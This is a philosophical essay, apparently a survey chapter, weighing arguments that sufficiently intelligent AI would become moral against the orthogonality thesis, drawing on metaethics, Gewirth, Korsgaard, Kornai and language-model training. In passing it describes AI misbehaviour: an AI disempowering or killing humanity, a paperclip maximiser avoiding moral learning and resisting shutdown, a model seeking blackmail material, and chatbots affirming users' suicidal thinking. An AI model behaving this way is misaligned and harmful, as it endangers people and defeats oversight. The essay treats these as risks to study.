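An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, gives a less absolute version of the argument. It assumes moral realism and argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including about morality. It concludes that superintelligent agents will probably have moral goals, because believing an act is wrong is a strong motive for not doing it. One commenter replies that these are only tendencies, which may be weak, and that other factors may work against them.

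Several weak tendencies in a row produce a much weaker one overall. Suppose intelligence affects moral beliefs, those beliefs affect goals, and goals affect conduct, with a correlation of 0.6 at each step. In the simplest model, the correlation between intelligence and conduct is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. An agent far above average in intelligence would then typically be only about a fifth as far above average in conduct, and many such agents would do worse than that.

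### Whether an AI would discover moral truths

There is currently no way to test the first link, moral realism. Armstrong leaves it out of his discussion of orthogonality because philosophers disagree about what it means as well as whether it is true.

The argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become moral depends on moral truths that apply to all intelligent agents, and some forms of moral realism do not include any. Another commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that morality is real but differs between species, because it is what being a social animal feels like from the inside. Ours would be different if we were more like lions or naked mole rats. On this view, an AI would be a new species, perhaps not a social one, and could know every truth about human morality without any of them applying to it.

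The case for the second link begins with an AI's general ability to reason. People worry about advanced AI because it might be good at thinking about almost everything. An AI that could take over the world would surely know calculus and know that no bachelor is married. If it can find mathematical and logical truths like these by reasoning, without measuring anything, it would be strange if it could not find moral truths the same way.

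Human beings may be a precedent, because evolution shaped our minds for survival and reproduction, yet we also use them to criticise our instincts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Most people who think about this man conclude that he is irrational, although evolution is very unlikely to have prepared them for the question.

Defenders of the chain add that we should not infer much from being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. We can also imagine a brilliant scientist who denies evolution, and a few such scientists exist, but we still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution because it would reason well about the evidence.

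The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because false moral beliefs do not make an agent's predictions worse the way false arithmetic does. Training that rewards accurate predictions therefore favours true arithmetic but not true ethics. It does favour accurate beliefs about what people consider right, but those are beliefs about people. Much of pure mathematics has equally little effect on predictions, but mathematicians share a standard of proof, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable.

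People use "rational" in two senses. An agent is procedurally rational if it weighs evidence properly and avoids contradicting itself. It is substantively rational if it also responds correctly to what is worth caring about. Parfit's man may be fully rational in the procedural sense, and irrational only because he wants something absurd.

Procedural rationality makes an agent's views more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets of moral views, and the agent cannot tell from the inside which one is true. An agent that started with strange values might end up with a more coherent version of them. Replying that a superintelligence would also be substantively rational assumes the conclusion. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's thesis, notes that Bostrom can allow that a superintelligence would have many true beliefs, as long as they need not include the ones we would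 like it to have.

Human moral knowledge may be less secure than the argument assumes. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for giving AI good values. These arguments start from the idea that natural selection favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true. If so, a moral belief can seem obvious to us without that being good evidence for it. An AI that learned its ethics from human writing would learn the same unreliable beliefs, and an AI that ignored human opinion would need some other starting point. Defenders of the chain answer that general reasoning lets us correct the beliefs evolution gave us. This is plausible for some of them, such as the belief that strangers matter less than neighbours, but we correct one moral belief by relying on others, which evolution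 may also have shaped.

An AI might also be able to discover moral truths and choose not to. If a paperclip maximiser expected moral knowledge to change its goals, it would have the same reason to avoid studying ethics as Gandhi had for refusing the pill. It might still come across moral truths by accident, for instance while studying human beliefs to predict what people will do. So the second link holds only if moral truths are hard to avoid, or if the AI does not foresee how learning them would change its goals.

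### Whether an AI without feelings could know that suffering is bad

Some moral truths seem to be about experience, especially the truth that suffering is bad. An AI that had never felt anything might be unable to grasp them. It could learn which injuries make people scream and which patterns of brain activity accompany pain, and still not know what makes pain bad.

One reply is that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to be conscious, perhaps because it would develop pleasure and pain for the same reasons that animals did. Nobody knows whether this is true, and even a conscious AI could have feelings very unlike ours. For example, an AI that felt pleasure only when it made paperclips might conclude that making paperclips is good.

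A second reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out that suffering matters without feeling any. In a similar way, someone born unable to feel pain can learn from others that it is terrible. But that person can compare pain to the fear and grief they have felt, whereas an AI with no feelings would have to rely entirely on what others reported.

The AI might also try to acquire the experience. If every alien we met told us that some unfamiliar state of mind was the best thing in existence, many of us would want to try it, because we already care about finding out what is good. A paperclip maximiser would try it only if it thought the experience would help it make paperclips.

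Second-hand knowledge of suffering may be enough for an AI to know what is right, but not enough to make it act accordingly. Perhaps people care about suffering partly because they know what it is like. If so, an AI that learned from books that suffering is bad could believe it and remain unmoved. More intelligence would not make up for the missing experience, so no level of intelligence would reliably make such an AI moral through knowing what is right.

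### Strong, conditional and defeasible internalism

The third link depends on motivational internalism, which comes in several strengths. Strong internalism, as Dung defines it, holds that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with a reason or a motive to act on it. Only the claim about motives helps the threshold claim, since an AI might have an excellent reason to spare us and still ignore it.

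Conditional internalists think that moral judgement is certain to motivate people only if they meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This allows for someone who is too depressed to care about what she knows she should do. If the condition is having a normal human psychology, an AI may never meet it, however intelligent it is. If the condition is being practically rational, more intelligent agents may be more likely to meet it, but only if practical rationality involves more than skill at getting what one wants, which a paperclip maximiser already has.

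On many internalist views, the motive can also be overridden. A soldier may judge that he ought to hold his position and feel some motivation to do so, but run away because he is terrified. An AI could likewise have some motivation to do what is right but act on a stronger motive.

Dung points out that if either of these weaker views is correct, the argument does not show that a superintelligence would be sufficiently motivated to act morally. He then argues that even if strong internalism is true, it would not be enough to show this.

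### The amoralist

His argument relies on the amoralist, who might even be a professor of moral philosophy. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. One explanation, which Dung takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, is that she uses moral words in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" she means roughly "what people call wrong". Another is that she has not fully mastered moral words.

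Dung then imagines a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this scenario and implies only that the AI was not making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting". Strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict how a machine will behave after studying a lot of ethics.

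So strong internalists can make the third link true by definition, but this makes the second much harder to establish. If an unmoved AI cannot make sincere moral judgements, it has not discovered the moral truth in the sense that matters. The defender must now show that intelligence leads to sincere moral judgement, which on this view requires the AI to be motivated already.

A defender might answer that an AI without genuine moral concepts has failed to understand something, and that a more intelligent one would understand it. Dung thinks this failure has nothing to do with intelligence, because the AI's judgements lack a connection to its motives. That is convincing if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. An AI without this connection can still predict every moral judgement people will make and which moral arguments will persuade them. Being motivated by those arguments would not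 make it any better at achieving its goals.

The reply is less convincing against someone who thinks the amoralist cannot see a real feature of the world, as a colour-blind person cannot see the difference between red and green. But intelligence does not cure colour blindness, and if moral blindness is similar, a superintelligence could have it too.

### Whether the moral motive would win

Even if moral knowledge always brings some motivation, an agent may still want something else more. Bostrom argues that this is enough for his thesis, because an agent with a sufficiently strong standing desire could pursue almost any course of action, however intelligent it was.

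*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* offers two ways of connecting moral belief with goals. The stronger claim is that judging an act wrong gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason never to want it for its own sake. The weaker claim is that a sufficiently rational agent will have some motive not to do what it believes is wrong, although other motives could outweigh it. By the essay's own account, the weaker claim does not guarantee that even perfectly rational and intelligent agents will be moral. The stronger claim would guarantee this, but only for ideally rational agents, so one would still have to show that a very intelligent AI must be ideally rational.

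A simple model shows how much the strength of the motive matters. Imagine an AI that wants paperclips and also gives some weight to human life. Let G be the number of extra paperclips it would gain by killing, H the number of people it would have to kill, and w the number of paperclips it would give up to spare one person. It refrains only if

w × H > G.

If w is one million, meaning the AI values one human life as much as a million paperclips, it will not kill one person for 900,000 paperclips, but it will for two million. To kill all 8 billion people, it would need to gain more than 8 million billion paperclips. Häggström estimates that a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, would contain 100 million billion, over twelve times as many. The AI would kill everyone if that were the only way to make such a heap.

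As an AI becomes more powerful, G can keep growing, while H cannot exceed the number of people alive. A moral motive that controls a weak AI may therefore fail to control a strong one. The AI would be safer if it also cared about future generations, because more people would be at stake, or if it treated killing as something it must never do under any circumstances. Moral knowledge would have to produce one of these motives, which is much more than internalists usually claim.

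People often fail to do what they think best because they are tired, tempted or afraid. Defenders of the chain can reasonably say that a superintelligence would not have this weakness, but the AI in the example already lacks it, since it weighs its motives correctly and does what it wants most.

### What philosophers believe

The first and third links have considerable support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgement and moral truth, 65.35 per cent accept or lean towards moral realism and 41.18 per cent accept or lean towards internalism. Slightly more, 44.80 per cent, accept or lean towards externalism.

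The argument needs both realism and internalism, and the two figures do not show how many metaethicists hold both. They do set limits, if we assume that the same people answered both questions. The two groups add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must overlap by at least

65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53 per cent.

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group, so it is at most 41.18 per cent. If a metaethicist's view on one question had no connection with her view on the other, the share holding both would be

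0.6535 × 0.4118 = 0.269, or 26.9 per cent.

Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. If he is right, the share of metaethicists who are both realists and internalists is below 26.9 per cent. For example, if 35 per cent of the realists were internalists, the share would be 22.9 per cent.

Philosophers in general are just as divided about internalism. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, the survey's results page for this question, reports that 41.01 per cent of 1,429 respondents favoured internalism, 39.33 per cent favoured externalism and 11.69 per cent were undecided. Internalism seems to have lost support since the 2009 survey, falling from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent while externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent, in a comparison that also counts people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

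These figures show what share of respondents hold each view, not how likely the view is to be true. Experts can all make the same mistake, and they can also favour a view without being sure of it. If every metaethicist thought realism 60 per cent likely, all of them might say they leaned towards it, and the survey would show 100 per cent support.

The answers are also hard to interpret because the question about motivation does not separate strong internalism from the weaker kinds, so fewer than 41 per cent of metaethicists may hold the kind that the argument needs. Respondents may also mean different things by "moral realism". The online comment *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* reports considerable evidence that ordinary people interpret metaethical questions in different ways, and predicts some of the same variation among the philosophers surveyed.

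The survey also does not cover the fourth link. On the second link, Dung says moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, plays only a minor role in current debates. But a philosopher can think that humans have moral knowledge without thinking that every intelligent machine would acquire it.

Häggström concludes from this uncertainty that we should give the "Tall Order" some probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk from superintelligent AI without removing it. If the whole chain had a probability of 25 per cent, and an AI that acted on the true morality would be harmless to us, three quarters of the original risk would remain.

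### Where this route would put the threshold

If there are moral truths, and each of the other three links begins to hold at some level of intelligence, the threshold is the highest of those three levels. For example, if agents can discover moral truths at human level, but the moral motive outweighs all others only at a thousand times human level, the threshold is the higher level. If one of the links never holds, there is no threshold.

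The threshold could be near human level if humans already know the main moral truths. An AI would not need to settle every question in ethics to be safe. It might be enough to know that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, which nearly all adults know. But people of normal intelligence also commit murder, and most of them presumably know that murder is wrong. A defender can explain this in two ways, both of which put the threshold higher. If murderers do not fully understand what they are doing, then discovering moral truths takes more than ordinary human intelligence. If they understand it but want something else more, then the fourth link does not hold at human level.

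Intelligent people have disagreed about ethics for thousands of years, which suggests that at least some moral truths are hard to find. If so, the level of intelligence at which AI systems reliably become moral could be far above human level, and we would have little idea what a moral AI would do. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* observes that if our own moral beliefs are mistaken, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us.

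Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, according to which we ought to produce as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests a compromise if we could still choose the AI's values. The AI would convert almost the whole accessible universe but set aside one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. If the chain held, we would not have that choice, and the AI would spare the Milky Way only if morality allowed it.

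A high threshold also leaves more time for harm before any AI reaches it. Another commenter on the same essay grants that extremely high intelligence might lead to moral conduct, but notes that an AI barely able to disempower humanity could still be far below that level.

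## Whether rational agency itself requires morality

Some philosophers think morality follows from being an agent at all, so there is no gap between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons must respect other agents to be consistent, so an immoral agent contradicts itself. The argument doesn't assume that moral truths exist independently of agents or that agents have a special desire to do right. If it works, even a paperclip maximiser's pursuit of paperclips gives it a reason to respect us.

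### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth developed the most detailed version in his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts from whatever an agent happens to want and asks what else she must accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
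2. I cannot achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore hold that other people should not take them from me, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
4. My ground for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground.
5. I must therefore accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

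"Good" here only means worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards robbing a house as good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choices. Well-being covers life and health, protection from losses such as theft and broken promises, and the means to achieve more, such as education and income.

Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC). It requires every agent to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of the people her actions affect, as well as her own. It forbids killing and enslaving people, and it requires us to help those who cannot secure freedom and well-being for themselves, if we can do so without a comparable loss to ourselves.

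The argument concerns what rational agents must believe about rights, and does not establish that the rights exist. Gewirth thinks this makes no practical difference, because there could be no better reason to do something than being logically required to accept that you ought to do it. The difference also matters little for safety, because an AI that believed we had rights and always acted on that belief would not kill us to make paperclips, even if the belief were false.

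### Kornai's proposal for AI safety

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using Gewirth's argument for the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) to limit what advanced AI will do. Mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so no AI can do it, however intelligent it is and however it rewrites its own code. We know this even if we can't predict anything else about the AI. Kornai wants to turn the PGC into a theorem that limits AI in the same way. He estimates that safety from an existential threat requires an error rate of at most one in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he thinks no physical safeguard could be reliable enough.

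Kornai writes that if someone can prove Gewirth's argument without error, it "will actually trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for AIs that can understand it. Armstrong argues against this kind of view and names Kornai as an example.

Kornai called for a version of the argument that a computer could check, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) produced one in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), theorem-proving software helped to find and fix some minor problems in the argument. This work is useful, but a computer can only check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If one premise is that needing freedom commits an agent to claiming a right to it, the software does not test whether that premise is true.

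The comparison with geometry is also flawed, because an AI cannot square the circle whatever it believes, but it could kill people even if doing so contradicted its own commitments. A proof of the PGC would only show that the AI was making a mistake. It would not prevent the mistake, just as people sometimes get 7 × 8 wrong even though the answer can be proved.

Even an AI that obeyed the PGC would protect us only if it recognised us as agents. Few people hesitate to poison termites, and anyone who thinks a goldfish is a mere automaton sees no need to value its freedom. A superintelligence might see humans the same way. To address this, Kornai suggests either designing AIs to recognise agents and to value this ability highly, or proving that every agent ought to have it. He has no such proof, and if designers have to supply the ability, intelligence alone does not make the AI safe.

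### From "I need this" to "I have a right to this"

Brown, in *Alan Gewirth*, lists three main criticisms of Gewirth's argument: that an agent could refuse to use moral language, that it need not claim rights for itself, and that it need not grant the same rights to others. The step where the agent claims rights for itself is especially doubtful. One test, from Pomona College course notes, is whether someone who needs a heart transplant to live must think she has a right to one. She needs it for every purpose she has, but she can want it desperately without thinking that anyone owes it to her.

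In defence, Gewirth argues that an agent who does not claim the right must accept that others may take her freedom. She cannot accept that, because without her freedom she could not achieve anything. Beyleveld, in *Williams' False Dilemma*, sets out a reply by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. An agent who had to choose between a rule that lets others interfere with her and a rule that forbids it would have to choose the second, but she can also make no rule at all. She can want people to leave her alone, and resist them if they do not, without thinking that they are either permitted or forbidden to interfere.

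Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can support only one of them. Each needs the plank to survive, and must survive to do anything else, so each may fight for it. Neither has to think the other is doing wrong. A paperclip maximiser could take the same attitude to people who want to switch it off.

Williams adds that if I could claim a right to whatever I necessarily want, I might as well claim a right to the success of all my projects, since I want that just as much. Gewirth's defenders answer this well by pointing out that any particular project is optional, whereas freedom and well-being are necessary for almost all projects. This explains why an agent would care more about freedom and well-being than about any single project, but it does not show that other people have a duty to provide or respect them.

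### From my claim to yours

Williams accepts that if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is also enough to give you one. But the right Gewirth has argued for so far may be too weak to restrain anybody. Gewirth calls it prudential because the agent bases it on what she needs for her own purposes. He thinks it becomes a moral right only when she extends it to everyone.

Beyleveld uses two agents, Albert and Brenda, to explain the problem. Albert's purposes give him a reason to oppose anyone who tries to take his freedom, and by the same reasoning, Brenda's purposes give her a reason to oppose anyone who tries to take hers. Albert can accept all of this and still lock Brenda up, because her reasons are not reasons for him to act.

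If Albert had started with the stronger claim that everyone has a reason not to take his freedom, he would have to accept the same claim about Brenda's freedom and leave her alone. But his need for freedom supports only the weaker claim, so Gewirth's argument seems to depend on "right" changing meaning partway through.

Beyleveld answers that this misdescribes Albert's reason. Albert claims freedom because he would otherwise fail to understand what it is to be an agent, not because of his particular wants. He also cannot think of himself as a particular agent without thinking of himself as an agent. Brenda's claim therefore rests on the same property as his, and Beyleveld concludes that both claims bind both of them.

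This shows that their claims have the same basis, but each claim could still concern only the person making it. Albert can fully understand that Brenda is an agent, and that she must defend her freedom if she wants to achieve anything, without having a reason to help her defend it. Unless her agency also gives other people reasons, he can treat her need as one more fact about the world. Beyleveld (1991) attributes resistance to Gewirth's argument to misunderstandings of its method. The examples of the sailors and the prisoner suggest a simpler explanation, that wanting others not to interfere is different from thinking they have a duty not to.

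### Korsgaard's version

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues for a similar conclusion without starting from rights. We can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives us a reason to act. When we decide that it does, we treat what we want as valuable because we have chosen it. Korsgaard thinks this commits us to valuing the source of that value, which is our capacity to choose for reasons. Other people have the same capacity, and she also thinks that reasons are by their nature shareable, so she concludes that we must value this capacity in everyone.

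The step from oneself to others is again the difficult one. A parent can treat her own child as more important than anything else, and know that other parents feel the same about theirs, without contradicting herself. An agent might likewise value its own rational nature above everyone else's. Korsgaard can rule this out if reasons are shareable in her sense, but someone who doubts that he must care about others will probably also doubt that reasons are shareable in that way.

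### Why be an agent?

Gewirth and Korsgaard both try to derive moral rules from what it is to be an agent. Philosophers call such theories constitutivist because they rely on the features that constitute agency. The usual comparison is with chess. Someone who is not trying to checkmate her opponent is not really playing, so anyone who plays is subject to a standard by which some moves are better than others.

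Enoch objects in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) that the standards of chess matter only to someone who has a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, a player should leave rather than look for the best move. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the feature that is meant to lead to morality. If we tell it that it is not really an agent, it can answer that it does not care. A constitutivist would have to give it some further reason to become an agent.

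Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we cannot step outside agency to question it, as a player can with chess, because asking whether agency is worthwhile and weighing the answer is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent that seriously asked for a reason to be an agent would already be exercising the agency it claims not to care about. If it only made the right sounds, it would be no more of a challenge than a parrot trained to repeat them. Enoch doubts that inescapability gives agency any authority over us, since a person falling from a great height cannot stop falling, yet it does not follow that she ought to fall.

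Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, agrees with Enoch that inescapability is not enough, and points out that people escape agency every time they fall asleep. His own defence is that only agents can act for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reason a shmagent has to become an agent, just as it makes no sense to ask a sleeping person for her reason to wake up. An agent can ask whether to remain one, for example if she is thinking of making herself unconscious to withstand torture. But the standards of agency can answer that question, even if they imply that she should stop being an agent for a while. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent.

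Silverstein's reply is the better of the two, because it does not depend on agency being impossible to leave. But both replies address whether agents have reasons to follow certain standards, and for safety we also need to know whether a powerful AI would be an agent in the required sense. Ferrero accepts that beings completely indifferent to the standards of agency can exist. Such beings could be dangerous to people even if he is right that they are no threat to constitutivism because they cannot take part in a philosophical argument.

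Ferrero does doubt that such a being would behave much like an agent for long. He uses "agency" to mean the ability to guide one's conduct by reasons, and to ask others for their reasons and give one's own. His doubt is more plausible for a parrot than for an AI that predicts and plans. An AI could be very good at achieving goals without caring whether it could justify them to anyone.

It is hard to derive morality from agency if an agent is anything that pursues goals effectively, a definition that a dangerous AI would meet. Morality may follow if an agent must also claim rights or value its own rational nature, but a dangerous AI may not be an agent in that sense. Kornai recognizes part of this problem, saying it is not entirely clear that an AGI would need the capacity to reason that Gewirth takes for granted. He also says that a loose coalition of AIs might deny having a single "I" to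 which the argument could apply.

### Where this route would put the threshold

Nearly all adult humans can reflect on their reasons, yet many steal and some commit murder, so this ability is not enough to make an agent act morally. Kornai acknowledges that humans often disregard the PGC, and he compares the risk of releasing an AGI to the risk of raising another human. Some humans become dictators, and an AI with the same character and much greater abilities could do far more harm.

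The threshold might instead be the level at which an agent can understand the argument. Kornai doubts that Attila the Hun, presumably a capable planner, could have followed it. Gewirth takes 380 pages to make the full argument, and Kornai finds it unclear how anyone unfamiliar with modern Western philosophy could grasp all of it. But philosophers who have studied it closely still disagree about whether it succeeds, and even a person who accepts it can give in to temptation.

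A defender can say that people act immorally because they are imperfectly rational. This explains the murderers, but it raises the threshold to a level of rationality that perhaps no agent can reach. An agent that checked the consistency of its beliefs about 400 separate yes-or-no questions by trying every combination of answers would have to check 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, combinations. That is more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Kornai cites as the computational capacity of the whole universe. Cleverer methods often avoid most of this work, and an agent could obey the PGC without removing every other contradiction from its beliefs. But if the argument shows only that perfectly consistent agents would act morally, it may not apply to any agent that could exist.

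Greater intelligence would not necessarily make an AI more consistent in the relevant way. An AI that claimed rights for itself and denied them to us might achieve its goals just as well despite the contradiction. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with contradictions all the time, as when someone eats cheesecake knowing that she shouldn't.

Kornai hopes that competition between AIs would solve this problem. He looks for a theorem showing that any system of logic that can prove more than one containing Gewirth's argument can also prove that argument. AIs that respected the PGC would then have an evolutionary advantage and would restrain the others. Kornai calls these remarks speculative. The theorem would show only that the best reasoners could derive the PGC. To conclude that they would obey it, Kornai has to assume that a sufficiently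 secure AI is its system of logic and does whatever it proves it ought to do.

In a later proposal, *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) treat this as an open question. They describe AIs that combine a part that proves theorems with a part that learns to maximise some quantity. Recalling Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, they ask which part should control the other. Much of the proposal is still a research plan, which includes trying different designs in a sandbox, a closed environment where an AI can do nothing except prove theorems. They hope for a "safety dividend", meaning that AI would become safer as it became more rational.

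That would require the reasoning part to overrule the other part when they conflict. An AI that reasoned only to satisfy its passions could become much better at reasoning and use that to get more of what it already wanted. Developers would have to choose the safer design and make it work, so the AI's good conduct would depend on their choices as well as its intelligence.

Another defence is that Gewirth and Korsgaard say what agents ought to do, not what they will do. Ferrero likewise says that weak-willed agents are no objection to constitutivism, because living up to the standards of agency can be hard. These standards must allow for failure, because if breaking them meant not being an agent, nobody could criticise an agent for breaking them.

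Human wrongdoing is not a counterexample to Gewirth's argument, because agents can fail to do what consistency requires. For the same reason, the argument doesn't predict that agents above some level of intelligence will act morally. Even if Gewirth is right at every step, the share of agents that act morally at a given level of intelligence could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. A moral threshold would also require evidence that more intelligent agents more often do what consistency requires, even when they have to give up something they want.

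## Whether learning to be intelligent brings good values with it

Even if rational agency does not require morality, AI systems might usually acquire good values through the same learning that makes them intelligent. Most intelligent systems that people build could then be moral, although someone who used a different method might still build an immoral one. This argument therefore supports only the typical version of the threshold claim.

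Dung argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. The weaker claim that intelligent AI systems typically become moral would be true if the usual ways of learning those abilities also produced good goals.

### How children learn about other people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares two ways an AI might become sensitive to ethical concerns. Engineers might build a general intelligence and add ethics afterwards. They could then presumably remove the ethics without making the system less intelligent. Alternatively, responding well to evidence and responding well to what matters ethically might have a common root, so that removing one would damage the other. Railton offers this as a hypothesis, based mainly on evidence about how children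 learn.

Infants depend on other people for almost everything, so they need to predict what people will do. They may start by assuming that other minds are like their own, but they predict better once they learn that other people want and believe different things. The same understanding is useful in ethics. A child who can tell whether someone broke a toy on purpose can better predict what that person will do next and better judge whether to blame them. By age three or four, children object to rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority.

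Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to misjudge how much their actions will harm their own interests. Brain imaging offers similar evidence, since ethical judgement seems to rely on regions people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. Railton says it is too early for a definitive picture.

Dung replies that a superintelligence could be the best in the world at working out what it ought to do without wanting to do it. This does not fully answer Railton, who means responding to ethical considerations as well as noticing them, but his evidence is stronger for noticing. He says that an AI without feelings could still empathise if it modelled other people's states of mind well and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals when it made decisions. Learning to predict people explains only how an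 AI could come to model their states of mind, since a con artist needs to understand people as much as a nurse does and is better off not caring about them.

Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful for a long time. But he argues that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, and that no known human community consists mainly of manipulative people. However, an AI can learn from a community without building one, because it can read what people have already written.

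Children's helpfulness may not come from intelligence either. Railton notes that two-year-old humans and chimpanzees reportedly solve problems about equally well on their own, but that only the humans spontaneously work together and share the rewards. This suggests that humans become so intelligent partly because they are already disposed to cooperate. An AI that became intelligent in another way might never acquire that disposition.

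### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claims more generally that no intelligence can cope with the real world without values to guide it. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both aided survival. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is judging it bad and, in effect, predicting that it is poisonous. Similarly, an animal's eyes pick out food and danger rather than recording everything in front of it equally.

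An agent without such filters would have too much to think about. Heylighen illustrates this with a simplified game of chess that has 30 possible moves at each turn and lasts 60 turns. The number of possible games is

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Philosophers and computer scientists call the difficulty of working out which of them matter the frame problem. Heylighen concludes that an AI that cared only about paperclips would be overwhelmed, because it would lack the many different values that help people to notice what is relevant.

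Chess is hard to reconcile with this argument. The AI company DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. With winning as its only goal, it learned which moves were worth considering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might likewise learn to pay attention to steel prices and ignore the weather on Mars. Heylighen could reply that the real world is much less predictable than a board game, but the extra filters an AI would need there would not have to be moral ones.

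Heylighen also argues that an AI could never eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips. If it replaced wooden parts with metal ones to avoid termites, for instance, the metal could rust. But people build factories and win wars without listing everything that could go wrong, and an AI could do the same.

Even if intelligence and values must evolve together, the values might be bad. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and traces human struggles for wealth and power to it. He thinks AI is safer because it did not evolve by natural selection. His case for good values in AI therefore depends on the source of current systems' values, which is mostly human writing.

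### Learning from human writing

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because authors usually write what their readers will find acceptable. An LLM completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will therefore choose a word like "wrong". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest machines and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero, even if it knows how to turn living tissue into paperclips.

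Training on human text is a good reason to expect LLMs to be closer to human values than an AI with a randomly chosen goal. For example, an LLM's most natural answers reflect the fact that people want paperclips for holding paper. *Monday AI Radar 22*, an AI newsletter, reports that Harry Law uses the term "alignment-by-default" for the idea that this training predisposes models to understand and pursue human values. It also reports Ryan Greenblatt's objection that current models show a pattern of everyday misbehaviour that could become catastrophic if nobody fixes it.

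Heylighen's estimate of zero is certainly too low. Human writing includes murder mysteries, war propaganda and admiring biographies of conquerors, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue these too. Heylighen makes an exception for models trained on text about the paperclip thought experiment, which is now widely discussed online. Even a tiny probability can matter when people use a system often. If one plan in a million were monstrous, a billion plans would include about a thousand monstrous ones.

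Heylighen also accepts that the values LLMs learn from text are less persistent than biological ones, and that developers must add safeguards. For example, an LLM might try to help a user who is about to lose their job by looking for information to blackmail the user's boss with. Further training to please users can also go wrong. Heylighen says that chatbots have encouraged users' delusional or suicidal thinking by agreeing with them.

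### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He agrees that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant person who has mastered philosophy and science can care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and good goals normally go together unless something separates them. He considers it possible that a paperclip maximiser would learn all of human moral philosophy to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal, but he thinks this should not be assumed.

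Aaronson calls his alternative to the orthogonality thesis the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If intelligence and goals were orthogonal, or at right angles, greater intelligence would not tend to bring better goals. At a slightly smaller angle, it would tend to bring slightly better ones. Statisticians can represent two quantities as arrows whose correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, so the correlation is zero at 90 degrees, about 0.17 at 80 and 0.5 at 60. Aaronson does not give a figure, but a pretty large angle would leave room for many intelligent agents with bad goals. His thesis is therefore a reason to expect some improvement with intelligence, but much more would have to be true for AI systems to become reliably moral above some level of intelligence.

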